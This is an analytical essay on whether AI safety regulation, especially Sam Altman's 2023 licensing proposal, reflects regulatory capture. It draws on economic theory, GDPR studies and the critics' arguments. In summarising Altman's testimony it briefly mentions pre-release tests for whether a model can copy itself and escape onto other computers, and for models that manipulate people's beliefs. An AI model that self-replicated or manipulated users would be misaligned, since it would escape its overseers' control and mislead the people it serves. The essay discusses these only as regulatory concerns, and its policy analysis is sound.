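# The regulatory-capture charge against AI safety advocacy

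## What regulatory capture means and how the charge can be tested

Regulatory capture happens when regulation shifts from serving the public interest towards serving the industry it is meant to govern. Economists developed the theory in the twentieth century from cases such as railways, airlines and trucking. Since 2023 critics have applied it to artificial intelligence, arguing that warnings about dangerous AI serve the leading AI companies because the rules proposed in response would keep rivals out or let the companies write their own rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave these critics an early example when he asked the US Senate for AI licensing.

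Critics who allege regulatory capture agree on little else. Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, an article on a venture capital firm's research site, quotes with approval the US Vice President, JD Vance. Vance told a summit in Paris that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the people or the incumbent. (An incumbent is a company already leading a market, here usually OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft.) Open-source developers are more concerned with who holds power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the site of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, warns of a society where only those rich enough to train large models, or unscrupulous enough to steal them, have the technology. The investors fear heavy rules, but the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation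 as a Barrier to Innovation* makes nearly the opposite complaint. It argues that official interest in extinction risk tied governments more closely to the industry and produced mostly voluntary, industry-led measures.

### Why an industry might want to be regulated

The theory starts with George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist who proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in that paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

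Stigler's argument starts from the state's unique power to coerce. An industry with political influence has reason to prefer control over who may enter the business to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms and the old ones then have to share it. One of his examples was the federal airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the regulator's creation in 1938. Another was trucking, where the number of licensed carriers fell for decades even though freight grew and would-be truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year.

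He argues that voters put up with this because each loses a little while the industry gains a lot. Oil import quotas, for example, cost each voter too little money to justify the effort of learning about them. The oil industry has a strong reason to pay attention, and it can offer a political party votes and resources.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. As he expected, the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways ran long hauls and so had less to fear from trucks. His results on occupational licensing were weaker, and he called them "not robust". An essay in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article, beginning with the phrase "as a rule", which it criticizes as an overclaim.

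Stigler observed that politics gives small firms more influence than the market does, which complicates the way people now cite him. When the government handed out oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8%. His theory predicts that an organised industry will get its way, but not that its biggest company always will.

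Bruce Yandle added moral campaigners to this account. When he reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he expected companies to complain about the expense, but he found that some feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for such laws out of conviction, and bootleggers support them because illegal liquor sells better when the bars are shut. Regulators are content too, since a simple ban is easy to administer. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in the debate over AI regulation.

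Yandle's Baptists are sincere and don't need to conspire with anybody, so the comparison is more favorable to the advocates than critics sometimes notice. It applies only if there is also a bootlegger, meaning a company that wants the particular rule and stands to profit from it. Identifying one for a given AI bill requires finding out who lobbied for what.

### When a costly rule still pays

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models one dominant firm surrounded by many small competitors. If something raises the small firms' costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can immediately raise its price or take more of the market, without first losing money as it would in a price war. Even if its own costs rise too, the dominant firm still gains so long as the price it can charge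 at its old level of output rises by more than its average cost.

If customers hardly cut back when prices go up, the price rises by nearly the full increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). If they would all leave at the slightest increase, the dominant firm gains nothing. Salop and Scheffman list compulsory product standards and other government regulations among the tools that can raise rivals' costs, and note that a standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

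Many of the costs of AI safety rules are fixed, though. Writing a safety protocol or hiring an auditor costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the older literature concentrated on costs that vary with output, and they extend the theory to fixed costs. When the cost is fixed, the incumbent gains largely because rivals leave the market or never enter it.

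The condition for that gain is short. Let C be what the incumbent pays each year to comply, L the yearly profit it would lose if a new rival entered, and d the amount by which the rule lowers the probability of entry. The incumbent gains when

d × L > C,

that is, when the profit protected by deterred entry exceeds the incumbent's own compliance cost. Take invented figures: compliance costs $5 million a year and a successful entrant would cost the incumbent $200 million a year. The rule then pays for itself if it cuts the chance of entry by more than 2.5 percentage points. That is a low bar, and it is why "the big companies would have to pay too" is a poor answer to the charge. The same inequality also shows where the charge fails. If a rule deters nobody, d is zero, and the incumbent has simply acquired a bill.

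Whether a rule deters anybody depends heavily on its exemptions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule costs every covered company $5 million a year. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 25% for a company with $20 million. If the rule exempts every company with revenue below $500 million, the smaller company avoids that cost.

| Yearly revenue (invented) | Burden with no exemption | Burden with companies below $500 million exempt |
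|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% of revenue | nothing |
| $499 million | about 1% | nothing |
| $600 million | about 0.8% | about 0.8% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

The burden has reversed between the smallest company and the largest, since the start-up pays nothing and the giant pays $5 million. But the heaviest relative burden now falls on the company just above the threshold, which may well be the challenger that the giant worries about most. A company at $499 million also has a reason not to grow, because crossing the threshold would cost it $5 million.

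The basis for the exemption also matters. Many AI proposals use a compute threshold, which applies the rule only to models trained using more than a set amount of computing power. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a billion dollars from investors could train a model above such a threshold and owe the full amount, whereas a revenue exemption would have spared it.

### What happened under Europe's data protection law

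There is evidence that compliance can favour large firms. The best-known example comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law enforced since 25 May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and audience-measurement services, more than 27,000 leading websites around the world used before and after enforcement began. In the week after the deadline, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15% for users in the EU, and the vendor market became more concentrated. In their March 2020 draft, Johnson and colleagues estimated that relative concentration rose by 17% and attributed the rise to websites being more likely to drop smaller vendors. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising vendors.

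Compliance cost is only one possible reason. Johnson and Shriver's slides on the same research, *Data minimization & concentration*, list several. Large firms have more resources for compliance. Users may consent more readily to a few names they recognise. Websites may also keep the large vendors because their products are better or because they seem legally safer. The consent explanation would not apply to an AI rule that did not involve user consent.

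In a second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. The fall in entry is closer to what Stigler had in mind, because it concerns firms that never start. But a count of exits doesn't distinguish abandoned apps from thriving ones, and it doesn't show which companies gained the customers.

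Industry groups lobbied to shape the bill that became California's 2018 privacy law rather than defeat it, according to Dickinson (2026) in *Law Proofing the Future*, a law review article arguing against technology-specific legislation. He also cites the state's own impact assessment, in which the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of compliance costs, but he grants that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights.

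These findings are a reason to take the entrenchment worry seriously, but they don't automatically apply to AI rules. Privacy law reaches almost every business that handles personal data, including the maker of a torch app, whereas a safety rule can be written to cover only the few companies with the largest models. A critic who cites the GDPR against an AI bill has to show that the bill covers the small firms in question.

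### Motives, market effects and risks

Critics often conflate three claims: that a rule's advocates have selfish motives, that the rule would entrench incumbents, and that the risks it is meant to address aren't real. Any one of these may be true even if the other two are false.

Motive is the easiest part of the charge to allege and proves the least. Bootleggers profit from Sunday closing laws whether or not drink ruins families. If an AI executive exaggerates a danger to win a licensing regime, the executive's bad faith is not evidence about the danger itself, but it is a reason to discount the executive's word. This matters a good deal when the companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, and much less when outside researchers can reproduce it. A selfish motive also doesn't show what a rule would do, because a company may misjudge its own interest, or legislators may amend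 a bill it supports until the bill no longer helps it.

Market effects also do not show whether a risk is real. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the view of Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory, that rules with real health or safety benefits can still hurt competition. His examples are drug approval and the American bank reforms of 2010. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can, but that does not mean untested medicines are harmless. Sincere campaigners can also back a rule that leaves three companies in control of a market without wanting or noticing that result.

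The inference also fails in the other direction, where safety advocates are the ones tempted to make it. A real danger does not justify every rule proposed to address it. The rule may do nothing about the danger, or make another one worse. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* raises this last possibility as a serious concern, because it treats concentrated control over powerful AI as the catastrophe to avoid. On that view, anyone defending a restrictive rule has to weigh entrenchment as one of its safety risks.

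Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, replies that not every safety rule amounts to capture, and notes that even challengers to the leading companies were asking governments to step in. Support from challengers is useful evidence about who expects to lose from a rule but, like support from incumbents, it doesn't show whether the rule is any good.

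### A standard of proof

If plausibility is not enough, what would be? The fullest answer comes from Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process or result in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

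- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Benefit to the industry is not enough to show capture, because it could come from coincidence, from error, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who points out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find them.

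In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek to abolish the new railway commission, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Writers on capture have quoted his letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted, and that separate evidence is needed to show whether the commission behaved that way. The same caution applies to leaked emails and careless interviews by AI executives.

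Their second distinction concerns how much damage capture does. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter let B be a regulation's benefits, K its costs and C the loss that industry influence causes. In the simplest version, capture is weak if B − K − C is still positive and strong if C makes it negative. To use invented numbers, if B is 100 and K is 40, the public is still better off with the captured rule than with none when C is 20, but worse off when C is 70. Only strong capture justifies scrapping or wholly replacing a regulation, and Moss and Carpenter suspect that it is rare. Many who raise the charge against AI rules go straight from "companies influenced this" to "there should be no rule", without checking whether the loss from that influence exceeds the rule's net benefits.

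Carpenter and Moss admit that demanding proof of intent may cause them to miss real cases, and lobbying often leaves no public trace. The public interest is also hard to identify. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This works for an agency with a long record but badly for AI, where the argument is usually about what the statute should say. Many AI proposals never became law, so there was no shift in policy to measure, and a single bill cannot meet the "consistently or repeatedly" requirement. For those proposals, the test should be whether the measure, as written, would have moved policy towards the industry and whether the industry was trying to bring that about.

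The main philosophical treatment of the subject, Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), operates at roughly that level. Metcalf argues for caution because the field has "enormous potential" for capture. He sets out the harms and injustices that captured safety rules could create and criticises several proposals for preventing them. Dickinson cites him for the reasons AI is so exposed: the technology changes fast, the companies know far more than the regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. This is wider than Carpenter and Moss's definition, since the organisation need not belong to the regulated industry. He warns that AI regulation is susceptible to capture, which is a good reason to read AI bills suspiciously but cannot show that any particular bill is captured.

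### Four kinds of capture

The quarrel between investors and AI Now becomes easier to follow once the kinds of capture have separate names.

Entry-barrier capture means rules that protect incumbents by making it costly, slow or illegal for others to compete. Stigler's airline example is the model case, and most complaints about AI safety from investors and open-source developers are of this kind.

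In weak-rule capture, industry influence leaves rules absent, soft or unenforced. Moss and Carpenter call this "corrosive" capture and think it is probably now considerably more common than attempts to expand regulation. The American AI policy specialists interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided regulation. Safety language can contribute to such regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies can present a technique such as synthetic data (artificial records that stand in for real ones) as a privacy protection while using it to try to move their data operations outside existing law.

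Agenda capture is industry influence over which harms regulators attend to and which they neglect. It can happen without bribery and with little lobbying. Moss and Carpenter discuss the related idea of "cultural capture", in which officials absorb an industry's worldview so thoroughly that they believe advancing its aims serves the public. AI Now's complaint about extinction risk is mostly a charge of agenda capture.

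Evaluator capture occurs when auditors or testers depend on the companies they check for pay, access or future jobs. It can make a strict law ineffective even if its text stays the same, because the officials who enforce the law rely on those evaluators' test results.

An accusation of capture is nearly untestable unless the accuser specifies the kind, because evidence for one kind can count against another. A company that lobbies to defeat a licensing bill is not using that bill to shut out rivals, though it may be seeking weak rules. The remedies also conflict, because loosening a rule to lower a barrier to entry gives a company that wanted a weak rule what it sought.

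### Monitoring, centralizing and the questions to ask

Proposals also differ in what they let a government or a company do. Monitoring measures make AI development visible through reporting, audits or chip tracking, without restricting who may develop it. Centralizing measures limit who may develop or release advanced AI, or let a few companies act together. The clearest example is licensing, which requires developers to get government permission before developing or releasing a model. Stigler explained that a licence is such an effective barrier because practising without one is a crime.

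The entry-barrier charge seems to fit centralizing measures much better than monitoring measures, because centralizing measures include a power to exclude companies. But monitoring measures can exclude companies too. A reporting duty that costs $5 million a year and has no exemption will keep some companies out as surely as refusing them a license would. A duty to report a model before release becomes licensing if an official can respond by banning the model. Even a monitoring measure that keeps no one out may suffer from weak-rule or evaluator capture if companies choose what to disclose or who inspects them.

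The following questions bring out these differences, and they apply to every company, whatever it says about safety. The first is whom the measure covers. Its thresholds and exemptions determine whether the cost falls on start-ups, on mid-sized challengers or on incumbents alone. The second is who can refuse permission. If nobody can, the measure is probably a monitoring one, and a critic has to show that its cost keeps companies out. If somebody can, it matters whether that is a regulator, a court or a group of rival companies.

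One way to test the charge is to look at who backed the measure and who opposed it. The useful evidence is the position a company took on the actual text, including the amendments it sought, because general praise for regulation does not commit a company to anything. Opposition from incumbents weakens the case that they designed a rule to protect themselves, but does not refute it. A company can oppose a bill in public while bargaining for better terms, and a rule can entrench companies that fought it.

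One test of the charge is who gained or lost. For a law in force, the evidence can come from market shares, firms' entry and exit, or enforcement. Noll warns that some winner will always turn up, so the charge also requires showing how large the gain was and what part the industry played in producing it. For a bill that died, the only evidence of who would have gained or lost is its text and what supporters and opponents expected, which is weaker than any of the website data Johnson and colleagues had.

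## Sam Altman's 2023 call for AI licences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the United States should license powerful AI models. Richard Durbin, the committee's chairman, said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman explained the proposal piece by piece in answers to different senators, so it is scattered through the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

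Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would impose. Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He wanted safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He also wanted independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, to audit whether the model met the standards.

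Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on which models would need a licence. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest and might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a capability threshold, though he thought it would be harder to write. Asked for examples, he named models that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and models that could help create novel biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work, and not for what models could do in 2023.

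These answers are not entirely consistent. Gary Marcus, another witness at the hearing, cited research in which opinionated language models had changed their users' views. If existing chatbots could do that, a persuasion threshold would have covered models on the market in 2023, including some small ones. Altman left open the definition that would determine who needs a licence, though he was improvising and had asked to send a considered list later.

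When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman, who was under oath, himself raised the best-known objection to his proposal, that it could create a burden "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers below the licensing threshold would face some rules but no intensive licensing.

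Other parts of Altman's testimony give his critics more support. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for only a few companies to build the leading models, and Altman saw dangers but also benefits, since a small group is easier to watch. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the new rules, Altman offered to send him recommendations. An agency staffed from a list supplied by OpenAI would have been open to capture from the start. Altman also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which removes one motive, but he still had a chief executive's ordinary interest in the company's success.

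Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the AI industry, also backed a licensing agency. He wanted a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, before any company released a system to 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. He was also the witness who named regulatory capture, warning of rules that amount to "greenwashing", where little changes except that the burden keeps small companies out. He supported licences, yet he voiced this objection before most of the investors did. He also said that anyone sitting beside Altman could see he was sincere about his fears.

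Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and the sceptic on the panel, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so, but that some AI tools might need a licence. She later agreed with Booker that one could imagine a specialised agency. IBM sold AI to businesses and had no model to rival OpenAI's GPT-4, so her position and Altman's suited their employers about equally well.

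Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted this approach, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He suggested letting injured people sue the companies instead, but four months later he endorsed a licensing plan.

### Who would have needed a licence, and from whom

Three documents added detail to the idea during 2023. *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published nine days after the hearing by Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, proposed licences for developers of highly capable general-purpose models and for the data centres that run them. The data-centre licence deserves more suspicion than anything Altman said, because Microsoft was one of very few companies that already operated such data centres, and the licence would have tied the building of advanced AI more closely to the large cloud providers.

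*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a July white paper with 24 listed authors, proposed safety standards for frontier models, reporting to regulators, and means of enforcement, the strictest of which was licensing. Seven of the 24 gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though according to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Under the proposal, a developer would get a licence to release a frontier model widely by showing that it met the safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence to develop might also be needed, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally long before the public does. The conditions might include security against theft and a risk assessment before each new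 training run.

Anderljung and colleagues were more hesitant about licensing than their critics tend to suggest. They considered it justified only for the riskiest activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate, and they thought that requiring it for 2023's models could be excessive. They listed regulatory capture and the centralization of power among the dangers of their proposal, and suggested subsidies for smaller developers and powers to act against abuses of market dominance.

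The senators were less cautious. In September Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, released a *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval rules for frontier AI, records that the framework made licences conditional on risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting, and gave the regulator power to audit applicants. The senators also named GPT-4 as an example of a model that would be covered, which Altman had tried to avoid, and included risky uses such as facial recognition as well as frontier models. The framework reflected Hawley's earlier worries by including a right to sue AI companies and conflict-of-interest rules to keep the regulator's staff independent of them.

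| Proposal in 2023 | Who would need a licence | Who would grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May | Developers of future models above a capability or compute line | A new federal agency |
| Microsoft's blueprint, May | Developers of highly capable general-purpose models, and operators of the data centres that run them | A new federal agency |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Developers releasing a frontier model widely, and possibly anyone training one | A government regulator that the authors left unnamed |
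| Hawley and Blumenthal, September | Developers of general-purpose models like GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses | An independent oversight body |

All four measures are centralizing, because each would have let an official refuse permission, but they would have affected different companies. Hawley and Blumenthal's version, for example, could have stopped a start-up from selling facial recognition, while Altman's would not have affected it.

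Licensing also had supporters with no AI model to sell, so it had Baptists, in Yandle's sense, as well as possible bootleggers. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told the Senate that the country needed a licensing regime. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, wanted a federal body to withhold approval until a developer could show that an advanced system was safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

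### What the critics objected to

The investor Marc Andreessen made Yandle's comparison famous in the AI debate. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published three weeks after the hearing, Andreessen (2023) said the bootleggers were the AI chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open source. He said on a podcast, as reported by Fortune (2023), that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" and a business that nobody could enter without large teams of lawyers and policy staff. He proposed letting the large companies build as fast as they liked but giving them no legal protection from competitors.

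The argument about lawyers is weaker than it sounds against the narrower proposals, because a company able to spend $100 million training a model can also afford a compliance department. An official who delays or refuses the licence might still stop the company, and Andreessen's talk of approved suppliers fits that danger much better. His essay also combined the charge with a separate claim, that killer software is fiction, which the cartel argument does not support.

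Marc Andreessen had considerable interests of his own. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, invests in AI start-ups, and in December 2023 it led a funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. He also sat on the board of Meta, which was giving away the weights of its Llama models. But a16z had bought OpenAI shares too, so it had not invested only in challengers. The firm has repeated the charge ever since. Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal officer, wrote in 2024 that the large technology companies had used a series of Senate forums to push for licensing that would shut out competitors. *The Little Tech Agenda*, on Andreessen's Substack, describes successful start-ups blocking the way for newer ones. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* extends the accusation to safety groups, claiming that their backers often gain from slowing down competitors.

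Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, gave a better example in a September 2023 conference talk called *2,851 Miles*, named for the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. In 2004 Philadelphia was planning a cheap citywide wireless network. Verizon, the established phone company, lobbied the Pennsylvania legislature, which passed a law stopping cities from selling broadband unless the local phone company had first declined to provide it, though Philadelphia negotiated an exception for itself. Gurley knew the story well because he had invested in a company that made equipment for such networks. The incumbent, the rule and the excluded rival are easy to identify in this case, and Gurley thought the leading AI companies were attempting something similar. But Pennsylvania had passed a law that explicitly favored the phone companies, while in 2023 the AI companies had produced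 only testimony and policy papers.

Free-market writers worried about how licensing would work as much as about who wanted it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued that licences could stifle innovation and that catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, as TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports. He also doubted that China would follow the same rules. Tom Wheeler, a Democrat who had chaired the Federal Communications Commission, came to a similar view from experience. His agency oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, he calls spectrum licensing a blunt instrument that put the rights of licence holders ahead of oversight of their behaviour, which means a licence can protect its holder from the regulator as well as from competitors.

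Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun defended open-source AI. Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, and that lobbyists were using the fear to argue for damaging laws such as licensing. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, and predicted that a few companies would control AI if they succeeded. Ng ran a fund that built AI start-ups, and LeCun's employer had based its strategy on open weights.

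Altman had promised to spare open source, but there is some support for the objection in the texts. Anderljung and colleagues list the ability to withdraw a released model quickly among prudent practices. Nobody can withdraw a model that strangers have already downloaded, so if a regulator made that ability a condition of the licence, it would rule out open-weight release of any covered model, even without mentioning open source. They also noticed that someone could take an open model just below a compute threshold and train it further until it passed the threshold. As a possible remedy, they suggested minimum requirements for openly releasing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. Matheny said more directly that he wanted to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability.

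Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, started from the same paper, which thanks him for comments. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* he points out that people with the full version of a powerful model have far more power than those limited to a restricted service. The public could use ChatGPT, but only OpenAI and its partners had GPT-4 itself. He argues that licensing would make this gap permanent and legal. People who crave power would then seek jobs in the licensed companies, or in the government departments that choose them, and would change even well-meaning organisations as they rose through the ranks. Howard's argument does not depend on Altman's motives, and it gets stronger the more powerful one expects AI to become.

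Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against licensing as a safety measure in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in their newsletter. They argued that as the cost of training falls, a government cannot restrict capable models to a few licensed companies, and that trying to do so would benefit incumbents and make society more dependent on a few systems, exposing everyone to the same flaws.

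A licence could remove commercial rivals and still fail to stop the most dangerous users. A start-up that wants American customers and investors has to obey the law, while a criminal group or a foreign government can train in secret. This mostly resolves the apparent contradiction between saying that a licence cannot be enforced and saying that it would protect companies from competition. How badly the licence failed to stop dangerous users would depend on how many of them could afford to train their own model, and in 2023 very few could.

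### Would the licences have stayed few?

Supporters of licensing could reply to nearly all of this that they wanted licences only for the handful of most capable systems. The texts support this, apart from Hawley and Blumenthal's. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a blanket exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and estimated that reaching that threshold would cost around $100 million or more in compute alone. No university laboratory or young start-up was close to that in 2023.

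The difficulty is that the price of any given capability falls. Suppose that reaching some level of ability takes compute F today, and that better algorithms divide the requirement by r every year. After t years it takes

F / r^t.

If F is 10^26 operations, the initial cost is $100 million and r is 3 (an invented value), the same ability costs about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four, even if chips get no cheaper. The effect of a licensing law then depends on how it sets its threshold.

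If the threshold is a fixed amount of compute, the cheaper model falls below it and needs no licence. Few companies are covered, but the public is exposed to the same ability that justified licensing. If the threshold is a capability, which Altman preferred, the cheaper model still needs a licence, and so does everyone who can spend $1.2 million on one. A law written for four or five large companies then applies to start-ups and universities too. A compute threshold that falls over time, which Altman and the white paper both considered, has the same effect. Legislators could instead license only the most capable models at any given time. That keeps the number of licences small, but models with a dangerous ability stop needing a licence once more capable ones appear.

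In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that it reported to be roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Based on the published size of the model and its training data, the run took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the limit for the suggested exemption. A rule requiring licences for models as capable as GPT-4 would have covered V3 on paper. In practice, an American agency could have restricted its use by American businesses but could not have stopped the training or recalled the downloads.

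The reply that licensing would affect only a few developers holds up in one case. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested exempting every model expected to be weaker than one already shown to be safe. If one year's frontier models turn out to be harmless, the exemption would then cover more capable models and licences would stay rare. If they turn out to be dangerous, regulators would have to license many more developers as more people became able to build them, or leave the danger unaddressed. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that if millions of people could build such models, it might be better to regulate how people use them and to build defences. For the most dangerous abilities, then, licensing might begin with a few developers, but there is little assurance that it would stay that limited. Enforcement would also become harder as licensing spread. The Knight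 First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that holding back nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, and a nuclear programme is much harder to hide than a cheap training run.

### The proposal's end and Altman's reversal

Congress did not turn any of these plans into law, so if the leading companies were trying to win a licensing regime, they failed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the largest developers to report on their models but did not require them to seek permission. The Senate forums that Ramaswamy complained about led to a bipartisan roadmap in May 2024 that did not propose a licensing agency.

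On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again, at a Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". He appeared with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that the four urged a hands-off approach. Fortune (2025) called Altman's testimony "worlds away" from his appearance in 2023. According to the AI forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose comments appear in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before the release of a model. Such approval had been central to his 2023 proposal. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, still gave OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

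Wildeford guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood, which had changed a great deal since President Trump's return to office. The reversal supports that reading fairly well, because it counts against the idea that Altman held a settled conviction about licences. In 2023 he had justified them by the power of future systems. By 2025 OpenAI's models were well beyond GPT-4, so by his own reasoning the case should have grown stronger. Still, he may have changed his mind honestly. In 2023 he had told Welch that an agency might slow American companies and let China move ahead, and DeepSeek's success gave that worry more weight.

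Altman's reversal is poor evidence that he had wanted a barrier against competitors. Low-cost rivals were a far greater threat to OpenAI in May 2025 than two years earlier, so a company set on shutting them out had more reason to ask for licences. But the reversal doesn't clear him of the charge either. In 2023 OpenAI was ahead and could expect to help design the agency. By 2025 it might have expected an approval requirement to delay its own releases while doing little to hold back a Chinese competitor whose model weights were already public. That alone could have led Altman to drop the idea of licensing, whether or not he had wanted a barrier in 2023.

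## AI ethics scholars on extinction warnings, the UK summit and the EU AI Act

In 2023, AI ethics scholars, who study the harm that existing systems do to people, expected talk of extinction to produce very little binding law, and expected that law to address hypothetical machines rather than the systems already sorting job applicants and filling the internet with fakes. Their charge of agenda capture and weak-rule capture sounded like Marc Andreessen's but was close to its opposite, because he feared heavy rules. They also objected to a few companies holding so much power, but they wanted governments to regulate those companies more tightly.

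The AI ethics scholars had less faith in open source than Ng or Howard did. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argued in a 2021 essay, *The Steep Cost of Capture*, that modern AI needs data and computing power that a handful of companies hold, so academics who study it come to depend on those companies. In 2023 she, David Widder and Sarah Myers West argued that developers of "open" AI also need the big companies' computing power. If they are right, defeating a licensing law would leave the largest companies about as dominant as before.

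### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The scholars' first target was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of late March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols.

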